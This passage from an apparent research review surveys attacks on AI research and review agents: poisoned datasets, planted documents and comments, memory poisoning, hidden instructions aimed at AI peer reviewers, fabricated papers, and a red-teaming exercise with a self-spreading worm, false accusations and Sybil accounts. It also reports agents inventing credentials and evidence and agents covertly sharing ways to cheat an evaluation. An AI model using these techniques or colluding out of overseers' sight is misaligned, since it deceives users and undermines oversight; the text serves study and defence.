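The descriptions explain this. For the data on AI and motivation, the attacker's README file criticised how the original researchers had collected their data and described improvements that never happened. The agent then had two datasets, one with a critique of the other. Agents also added credentials that nobody had claimed. One agent said the poisoned study was preregistered, meaning that its researchers had filed their plan before collecting data. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original also cited the copy.

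These observations come from the logs, and Gyevnár and colleagues don't count them, so we don't know how common they are. Every poisoned dataset also came with a misleading description, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the false numbers. But the descriptions relied on persuasion and contained no commands, so a filter for instructions would be unlikely to remove them.

The agents' choices were sometimes understandable. The authentic hiring data stop in 2021, the authentic traffic data stop in mid-2018, and the authentic vehicle data lack the mileage needed for a fair comparison. The poisoned copies filled those gaps. A human researcher would also be tempted by a newer, fuller version whose description lists the faults of the old one. Honest corrections look like that too, so if an exchange taught its agents to ignore such versions, its early errors would remain uncorrected.

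### An audit with five provenance checks

A second experiment tested two defences that any user can add in plain language. It used the minimal prompt throughout and had another 450 runs, 150 for each of three conditions. In the baseline condition the agents had no defence. In the second they had a "scientist persona", a passage in their standing instructions describing an honest, critical scientist who is rigorous about statistics. The third combined the persona with an audit of each dataset's provenance. The audit has five separate checks:

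- **Referencing papers.** Does at least one credible publication cite or use the dataset?
- **Social markers.** How many stars, downloads and citations does it have?
- **Statistical anomalies.** Do simple measures such as the range, mean and median reveal impossible values or oddly uniform distributions?
- **Related datasets.** Do other datasets on the topic agree with it in scale, distribution and structure?
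- **Poisoning caution.** Might somebody have manipulated the data on purpose to distort the results?

The agent then combines the answers into one risk assessment.

| | Baseline | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full or partial success for the attacker | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

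With the persona, the attacker still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. The audit reduced this to none of 150 runs, though the true rate could still be above zero.

Agents used the poisoned data in 60 of 150 audited runs (40%), but no attack fully succeeded. In 13 of those runs, false data reached the statistics or conclusions, but the agent added a caveat or suspected an error. In the rest, the agent either recognised the manipulation or kept the false data out of its results. A caveat may be enough for one scientist reading one report, but on an exchange other agents will summarise that report, and the next reader may receive the number without the warning. The experiment ended with the first report, so it didn't measure whether warnings get lost in this way.

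Gyevnár and colleagues also examined which checks predicted that an agent would label a dataset high-risk. The odds ratio here is the factor by which the odds of that label change with each step on a check's scale. It was about 648 for disagreement with related datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for missing papers and 30 for weak social markers. The caution about poisoning was not among the strongest predictors, but judging from the logs, it seems to have prompted agents to consider manipulation in the first place.

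The agent produced the label by combining the five checks, so these ratios mostly reflect how it weighed its own answers. Nobody ran the audit with one of the checks left out, which would show how much each contributes.

The audit rejected authentic datasets in three cases, a false positive rate of 2%, because those datasets contained real anomalies. This rate is low, but it might be higher on an exchange, because the authentic datasets in this study were established ones from known sources. A new result from an unknown laboratory has no citing papers and few downloads, so it would do badly on two of the five checks even if its authors were honest.

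The three agents tended to miss different cases. If a scientist treated a dataset as suspect whenever any of them flagged it, detection would rise to 20% at baseline, 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit. Running three agents costs more than running one, and together they would raise more false alarms.

### Could an attacker who knows the checks pass them?

The second experiment kept the original attack, so the study didn't test an attacker who adjusts to the audit. Gyevnár and colleagues say that more advanced adversaries might require further measures, which they left out of scope. They have published the audit's instructions, so a real attacker could test a dataset against them before uploading it.

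Some of the checks look easy for an attacker to pass. On a server that publishes papers without review, an attacker can post a paper that cites their own false data, and fabricated papers may also get through automated review. Social markers are even weaker, because three of the four repositories count an owner's own downloads. The check for anomalies mainly catches careless forgeries, since an attacker can calculate the same means and ranges as the auditor and correct whatever stands out.

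Agreement with related datasets should be the hardest check for false data to pass, because the attacker doesn't control other people's data. A false result that stays close to everyone else's can pass, but it does less damage. The check helps little when nobody else has measured the same thing, as with the invented traffic records after 2018 if no other source covers those years. It also fails if the attacker can publish several false datasets that agree with one another.

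*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write long reports with citations. The attacker invents a measure of quality, and an agent that adopts it as a standard for comparing products may then recommend the product the attacker wants to promote. The attack contains no instructions, and injection detection didn't stop it. In 3,520 simulated runs, it made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while prompt injection with the same budget had almost no effect. The paper's own defence, which is related to the five-check audit, tags material by provenance. It preserved the quality of the reports, but an adaptive attacker could bypass it by spreading the misleading material over several websites. The five-check audit needs a similar test before anyone relies on it against a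 determined attacker.

### False claims in documents

False claims in prose can mislead agents just as false numbers can. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting false conclusions for 100 research tasks and added them to the material that deep-research agents could retrieve. They tested two open-source research systems, each with three models. Without the documents, no report endorsed the false conclusions. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. The average was similar with three documents (61.0%) and five (58.3%).

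Agents adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when they saw three documents written as scientific papers, compared with 37.5% when the same claim appeared as social media posts. Format can't help agents judge claims on a preprint server for agents, where everything looks like a paper. Timing had an even larger effect than format. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, presumably because no later search could contradict them.

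The agents' models were able to recognise these falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and the three models that ran the agents were among the five. The models rejected the claims when asked directly whether they were true, but often accepted them during a research task. This fits the result of the audit, which also worked by making agents stop and question claims. But the test therefore left out falsehoods that were hard to check, and subtler ones might mislead agents more often.

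General advice to verify was not enough. In one of the two systems, adoption without a defence was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. A prompt telling the agent to treat claims as unverified until it found independent support reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the range was 15% to 62%, so for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. A likely reason is that the checking agent searched the same contaminated material and could take the false document as confirmation.

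### A comment on a page that agents already read

An attacker may be able to add false data to an existing page instead of publishing a new document. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source research systems with 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of everything the systems retrieved, and the same few pages kept turning up for differently worded questions. One system fetched the same YouTube page for 11 separate questions comparing products.

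The researchers then took the most frequently retrieved page for each topic and added about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist. They made the change in the search results on their way to the agent, so nothing false went online. Let E be the event that an agent receives the altered text, and M the event that its report names the invented product. No report named the product without receiving the text, so

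Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M given E).

| System | Received the text, Pr(E) | Named the product if it received the text, Pr(M given E) | Named the product, Pr(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Pr(E) depends largely on what the search engine returns, so a better language model may not lower it much. Pr(M given E) depends on the agent's judgment, and might be lower with current models than with GPT-4o mini, which all three systems used. Even with GPT-4o mini, the rate varied by topic. Among the runs that received the text, the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but an unknown cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time.

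After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov responded by testing 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

For the commercial systems from OpenAI and Google, the researchers only counted citations, because an attack would have meant putting false content on the live web. User-editable pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's, so the two products may differ considerably in how exposed they are.

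None of the simple defences worked without a drawback. Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack through those sites and barely changed automated quality scores (4.26 against 4.30 out of 5). But these scores poorly reflect the loss of first-hand experience, and the block doesn't cover editable pages elsewhere. The planted sentences were more fluent than real users' comments, so a filter that discards text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, would remove the real comments and keep the planted ones. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report differed from its clean version by only a sentence or two.

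Exchanges that let agents comment on papers and hypotheses have the same weakness. A comment on a popular contribution reaches that contribution's readers even if the commenter has no reputation. If the platform delivers the page as one block of text, an agent may also fail to notice that the paper and the comment have different authors.

### False entries in memory

Once an agent accepts a false claim, it may save the claim and use it weeks later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases in which harmful material enters an agent's memory and a later, separate task draws on it. With clean memory, ten models gave the right answer 94.4% of the time on average. With poisoned memory, they gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o did (66.9% against 54.7%).

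The material entered through a user message, a tool output or a note from another agent. Tool outputs and notes from other agents corrupted later behaviour more often than user messages did. This is a safety concern because a shared memory consists largely of notes from other agents. Selection may explain part of the difference, because human reviewers removed many of the notes that seemed implausible coming from another agent, so the rest may have been unusually convincing.

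Gao and colleagues also varied how the attacker stored the falsehood. The simplest attack puts it in a single record. A split attack spreads it over several records that each look harmless. Suppose one note in B's memory says that the March measurements came from the new instrument, and another says that the new instrument reads 10% too high. If the second note is false, an agent that retrieves both will adjust accurate data for a 10% error that doesn't exist. A dormant attack uses a record that matters only under some later condition, such as a false calibration rule for tests above a certain temperature.

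The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted:

| Defence | Single record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Preferring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Language-model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
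| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

A check that runs before a record is saved can't account for which other records the agent will later retrieve with it, or what question will prompt the retrieval. Such a check works well when one record contains the whole falsehood, but less well when the harm depends on a combination of records or a later condition. Blocking every record that might contribute to harm would leave the memory nearly empty. A split attack fails unless the agent retrieves all the pieces together. With defences at the saving stage, 38.6% of split attacks got into memory but failed because a later search missed a piece. When the agent retrieved every piece, the attack worked 83.6% of the time.

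PromptGuard's fairly good results here don't contradict the poor detection rates that Dash and colleagues found for attacks without cues, because *MemPoison* mixes false facts with planted instructions and preferences, and only 277 of its 1,227 cases are false facts. Its tasks come from programming and office work, so it offers only indirect evidence about scientific memories.

How freely an agent saves and reloads its memories seems to matter at least as much as the filter. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. When a document contained a plausible false fact, OpenClaw saved it 8.3% of the time and Hermes 64.5%. The saved facts later influenced OpenClaw's behaviour 5.9% of the time and Hermes's 42.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall chance that a false fact influenced the agent, about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Some personal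 assistants save almost everything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) got misleading or malicious content from emails into memory about 98% of the time, and the assistants later acted on it in about 60% of cases. Screening memories at both saving and retrieval sharply reduced the attack's success.

Hermes is more vulnerable because its instructions encourage it to save more and it automatically loads its saved memory at the start of every session. Both features help with research that runs for weeks, so laboratory B may well want them. But current agents have no robust way to record where a memory came from. If B's agent has saved the figure of 91%, removing A's package from the exchange won't remove it from the agent's memory, and B may have trouble identifying which later plans relied on the figure.

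## Can AI reviewers keep bad results out?

A false figure is hard to remove once other agents have saved it, so it makes sense to stop it before it reaches the exchange. Journals try to do this with peer review, but agents write too fast for people to review everything. Platforms such as aiXiv therefore use language models as reviewers, and some conferences for human researchers have started doing the same. The AAAI 2026 conference, for example, added one AI-written review to two human reviews in its first round (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI reviews science*).

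An automated reviewer is an attractive target. It has to read whatever authors submit, so an attacker doesn't need to get the paper into search results first. Authors can often run similar commercial models on their drafts and revise until the verdict is good. Acceptance also makes a paper more credible to agents that find it later, so fooling one reviewer can mislead many readers.

A manuscript can contain instructions meant to manipulate an AI reviewer, or it can present unsound results persuasively. A model that ignores every instruction in a manuscript may still accept its unsound results.

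### Instructions addressed to the reviewer

Wang and colleagues report that in mid-2025, researchers from 14 institutions were found to have hidden requests for good reviews in 17 computer science preprints. These requests may not have worked well. When Collu, Salviati and colleagues (*Publish to Perish*, 2025) tested five prompts from real preprints on GPT-4o, they found no measurable effect on its scores.

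Their own hidden prompts worked much better. They asked GPT-4o to review 26 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected, using four review requests written by working researchers. The average score was 7.93 out of 10 without an attack, which is generous for rejected papers, and 9.79 with the more effective of two hidden prompts. On two of the papers, the same prompt raised o3's average from 6.40 to 9.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores rose less, from 7.23 to 8.19 at most.

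Collu and colleagues suspect that the hidden prompts in real preprints failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and looked like part of the paper. Their own prompts imitated the markers that set off a user's message, so the model could mistake the hidden text for more of the request. When they removed the fake markers from another of their hidden prompts, its success rate on two papers fell from at least 90% to at most 5%.

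For newer models, the best comparison is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 898 papers from three past conferences. Its attack altered a font so that people saw a harmless notice while software extracted a command to review the paper favourably. The table shows how often papers that had scored below 8 got 8 or more after this attack. The ranges cover the three conferences.

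| Reviewing model | Papers scored below 8 without the attack | Share of these raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14–48% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6–29% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99–100% | 0% |

Resistance to attack depends more on the model family than on the release date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier. Llama 3.3 70B gave at least 93% of the papers a score of 8 or more even without an attack.

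The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that they resist one blunt, widely known command. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the command mattered most, and the best wording almost fully controlled the outcome. An adaptive attacker would look for a wording that effective against each model.

### What conferences have done

Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers who break the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submission telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. They caught 795 reviews this way, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers those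 people had submitted.

In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The low rates in the table are hard to explain alongside this result unless compliance depends on what the instruction asks for. A model that refuses to inflate a score may still obey an instruction that looks harmless, so a low success rate for demands for praise doesn't mean that the model treats the manuscript purely as data.

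Banning AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk either. ICML's trap flagged about 1% of all reviews, probably catching only the most careless reviewers who broke the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey after the conference that they had used a language model.

ICML considers it misconduct for authors to hide prompts to get good reviews, but accepts hidden prompts that detect AI use (quoted in Willison, 2025). ICLR 2026 also classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). These penalties deter people who have a reputation to lose, but would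 do much less on an exchange where a banned author can open another account in a minute.

The traps can also mislead careful reviewers. NeurIPS 2026 planted its own hidden prompts, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written them. If an exchange copied this method, its most careful agents would reject honest papers because of text the platform had added.

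### How aiXiv looks for hidden instructions

aiXiv scans manuscripts before its reviewers see them. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, describe five stages:

1. Software extracts the text along with its layout: font size, colour, position on the page and character encoding.
2. A set of fast rules looks for known attack phrases, white text, zero-width characters and unusual encodings. This stage casts a wide net.
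3. A language model examines the flagged documents for commands and biased content. Further checks look for passages that don't fit their context and for tricks that rely on switching languages.
4. The system assigns each confirmed anomaly to a type of attack. One document can have several.
5. The system combines the severity, type and location of the anomalies into a risk score, and holds back the manuscript if the score passes a threshold.

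The developers added synthetic attacks to 36 of 105 recent computer science papers. White text made up 30% of the attacks, instructions in metadata 25%, invisible characters 20%, mixed languages 15%, steganography (data hidden inside other data) 7% and "contextual" attacks 3%. The detector was right 84.8% of the time across all 105 papers. It scored 87.9% on a separate set of suspicious real documents, whose size the developers don't give.

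Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 66% on the synthetic set. An accuracy of 84.8% means 16 errors in 105 papers. At one extreme, the detector missed 16 of the 36 attacks and raised no false alarms; at the other, it caught every attack but also flagged 16 of the 69 clean papers. The developers don't report how the errors split between missed attacks and false alarms, which an exchange's operators would want to know before letting the detector reject papers.

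Another weakness is that only documents flagged by the rules reach the language model, so an instruction in ordinary black type and unremarkable wording may never reach it. The test had about one contextual attack, far too few to measure this. Attackers can also disguise the words that rules search for. When Collu and colleagues did so, one of their hidden instructions still worked on GPT-4o 79% of the time, down from 93%.

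Comparing the text with an image of the page is a promising addition. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a review system that gives Claude each PDF in both forms, and reports that the system noticed injected text partly because the text was missing from the image. This comparison wouldn't expose an instruction inside a figure, one of the attacks tested in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026).

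### Papers that persuade without instructions

Small changes in wording can shift an AI review even when the paper contains no instructions to the reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewriting only the abstract, without changing the science, raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. GPT-5.4 mini never raised a paper to 8 in the hidden-command test, but its resistance to instructions gave it little protection against persuasive rewording.

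Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) went further in *BadScientist* and fabricated whole papers. Their agent, running GPT-5, took a topic in AI research, invented results without running any experiments, drew figures from them and wrote the manuscript. It had no information about which models would review the paper and got no feedback from them. It used five strategies, separately and together: claiming dramatic gains, choosing flattering comparisons, adding statistics to make the work look rigorous, polishing the presentation, and including a proof with a subtle gap.

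Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed every paper, and the team averaged their overall scores. To set realistic acceptance thresholds, the team first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. Real papers that scored at least 6.67 had an estimated 50% or higher chance of having been accepted by human reviewers.

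| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, even the least successful strategy did about as well as real submissions to ICLR. Claiming dramatic gains worked best, although such claims should raise the most suspicion. Jiang and colleagues report no results for plainly written fabricated papers, so the table can't show how much each strategy helped.

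The AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it highly. GPT-5 identified the reviews that raised such concerns. Depending on the strategy, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had questioned. For o4-mini the share was 50% to 100%, but it questioned so few papers that those percentages are unreliable. A human editor who read the comments might have stopped these papers, but a platform that uses only the scores would publish them.

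The team tried two remedies on a new set of 50 fabricated and 50 real papers. In the first, each reviewer also had to decide whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, and to quote evidence. The share of papers flagged with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The published figures don't separate fabricated papers from real ones, so some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers. In the second, the models only looked for fabrication and wrote no review.

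| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review and detection | 82% | 45% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, review and detection | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, review and detection | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% |

Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted. This would at least connect the concerns to the decision, but these detectors would give senior reviewers a lot of extra work. If 50 of 1,000 contributions were fabricated, the best detector, o3 with both tasks, would flag about 41 of them and about 427 honest ones, so senior reviewers would have to check about 468 papers.

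These reviewers are now old, and each read the paper once, with no literature search and no way to run code. GPT-5.4 grades much more strictly in Li and colleagues' tests and might accept fewer fabrications. But even a better reviewer can't tell a carefully invented measurement from a real one from the manuscript alone, so some proposals have the reviewer rerun the code or check a formal proof.

### Other ways to influence the verdict

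Wang and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of review they target, and mark which have some evidence behind them.

| Stage | Some evidence | Theoretical so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training and retrieval | Slanting the material a reviewer learns from or consults | Planting a hidden trigger in training data |
| First screening | Overstating the work in the abstract and conclusion | Copying the structure of a strong paper |
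| Full review | Hidden instructions; stacks of keywords and praise; conclusions that outrun the evidence | Padding with mathematics and jargon |
| Authors' reply | Confident objections with no new evidence | |
| Whole system | Exploiting prestige | Inferring the scoring rules from many submissions; faking a consensus with many accounts |

They then tested several of these with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 as reviewers, on 100 papers from ICLR 2025, a quarter of which the conference had rejected. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 10, with "n.s." for changes that chance could explain.

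| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper attributed to a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper attributed to a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded neutrally | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.07 (n.s.) |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident reply with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Related work summarised favourably | +0.16 | +0.03 (n.s.) |
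| Related work summarised unfavourably | −0.06 (n.s.) | −0.31 |

Most of these shifts would matter only to a borderline paper. The confident reply is the most useful to an attacker, since it raised scores for more than four papers in five and lowered none. Wang and colleagues didn't test a neutral reply, though, so part of the rise may come from asking the model to score the paper again. Attackers could use confident replies on platforms that let authors answer their reviewers, such as aiXiv.

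Bold wording lowered scores slightly, which gives little support for listing keywords and praise among the attacks backed by evidence. The penalties for being cautious or unknown mainly affect honest authors. An unknown laboratory that states its uncertainty carefully could lose points for both, while an attacker can claim any affiliation the exchange doesn't verify.

### Are five reviewers safer than one?

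The usual reply to all this is that several models are harder to fool than one. aiXiv requires three votes out of five for that reason. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts a bad paper with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five accept it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The panel of five reviewers cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. If all five make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%.

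Real panels probably lie somewhere between. Suppose every model accepts the same 10% of bad papers, perhaps because they all tend to trust dramatic gains. Each reviewer accepts each of the other 90% independently with probability 1/9, so its overall error is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The panel now accepts about 11% of bad papers, nearly twice the rate for independent reviewers. A majority vote of 25 independent reviewers would accept fewer than 0.1% of bad papers, but with these shared errors the rate can never fall below 10%, however many reviewers are added.

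Majority voting raises the error rate when reviewers are wrong more often than right. If each reviewer independently accepts a bad paper 60% of the time, a majority of a five-reviewer panel will accept it 68% of the time.

*BadScientist* contains a more general version of the argument for panels. With M equally weighted reviewers, its bound is

Pr(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)),

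where γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of a single review, and scores run from a to b. The bound shrinks exponentially as M grows, but the derivation assumes independent reviewers. It also counts a decision as wrong only if it differs from the one the models' own expected score would give. If that score is above the threshold for a fabricated paper, adding reviewers makes its acceptance more certain. This is how the panel could have sound mathematics behind it and still accept up to 82% of the fabrications.

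Real models seem only partly independent of one another. Wang and colleagues' two reviewers moved in the same direction on prestige, caution and confident replies, which suggests shared weaknesses. Hidden commands affected the Gemini models far more than the GPT-5 family, so a panel drawn from several companies should resist a command that works on only one company's models. But an attacker can put a separate command for each model in the same paper. When Collu and colleagues did this for three companies' models, each model was about as vulnerable as it had been to its own command alone.

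Current models raise different objections when they review papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), 33% to 62% of reviews by Gemini 4 models pointed out a mathematical or technical mistake, compared with 8% to 29% of reviews by GPT models and none by Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. GPT models more often objected that a paper claimed more than its evidence supported (50% to 79% of their reviews, compared with 17% to 33% of Gemini's). These differences are encouraging for mixed panels, but they don't prove that the models would miss different fabricated papers.

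A majority vote can waste that variety. If only one model notices a gap in a proof, the others outvote it, much as averaging diluted o3's doubts in *BadScientist*. Lenient and strict models can also cancel each other out. When aiXiv's panel voted on ten revised papers, DeepSeek V3 accepted all of them and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted none, so a paper passed only if at least two of the other three models accepted it. Two of those three, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, came from the same company. If one party controlled several reviewers, their votes would not be independent at all.

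Letting any single reviewer block a paper would make better use of differences between models, but it would also block more honest papers. If each of five independent reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of honest papers, the chance that at least one rejects a given honest paper is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That chance would be lower if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

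## What can colluding or fake agents do that one attacker cannot?

An attacker with several accounts or several partners can fake independent agreement, which a single account can't do. Laboratory B's agent has good reason to trust a battery result more after three other laboratories confirm it, and review panels, votes and reputation scores rely on the same reasoning. One persuasive agent can still do a lot of damage alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a single adversarial agent cut the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

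### Why accounts agree when they are wrong

Several accounts may back the same false result because their owners are cooperating, because one party runs them all, or because different parties' models made the same mistake. These three cases need different remedies, even though the posts look alike.

| | Who is behind the accounts | Intent to mislead | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Several parties who cooperate | Usually | A check by somebody outside the group, or patterns in who reviews whom |
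| Sybil identities | One party | Yes | Tracing the accounts to their owner |
| Correlated error | Several independent parties | No | A test that doesn't rely on the shared model or data |

An identity check can catch Sybil identities, which are fake identities controlled by one attacker, but colluders will pass it because they really are separate people. No test for dishonesty will catch a mistake that honest laboratories share.

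Collusion doesn't require an explicit agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no way to communicate. If owners on an exchange reward their agents for acceptances, each agent could similarly learn to give generous reviews to agents that have reviewed it generously. Agents can also cooperate against their owner's wishes. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a public wiki to share ways to cheat. Reid and colleagues warn that some agents may collude through covert channels, which ordinary monitoring of messages would miss.

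Correlated error is innocent, but it can waste most of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

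where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding judges barely helps, because n can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs but right on only 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

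Kohli's judges are older models, and people often disagree about such sentences too. But the problem persists in a recent test with factual questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

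So even honest confirmations can provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If agents from three laboratories analyse A's data with models as correlated as Kohli's, their three confirmations count as about 1.7 independent ones.

### Microsoft's attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live platform inside the company, where more than 100 agents each acted for a human owner. The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Every few minutes, a timer woke each agent, which could then post on a forum, send direct messages, trade goods or make payments. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of history and established reputations. As basic protections, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and blocked those with low reputation scores from using certain tools.

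The first attack was a worm. The attacker sent one message, presented as a game, to one agent in a test group of six. Each agent that received it disclosed private data about its owner's wallet, picked another agent and forwarded the message. The message reached all six, returned to the first agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. Each agent infected exactly one other, so under the earlier spreading model the worm neither grew nor died out by itself.

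In the second attack, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the warning wrote 108 of them. Other agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the record led back to them.

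Almost everyone in the thread was a real agent with a real owner, and most joined in without the attacker contacting them. This attack used no fake accounts, so limiting each person to one account would not have prevented it.

The third attack did use Sybil identities. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the standard sign-up. Each contacted the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. An agent that tried to check the story was therefore asking the attacker. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

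These victims tried to be careful by looking for confirmation from several sources, which is good practice when the sources are independent. Some agents saw the flaw, and one replied that agreement among many agents is not a credential.

In a fourth attack, the attacker gave an unwitting agent a made-up assignment to question a fellow agent. The first agent rewrote the short request as a friendly questionnaire, and the second disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The second agent never heard from the attacker, so the request appeared to come from a helpful peer.

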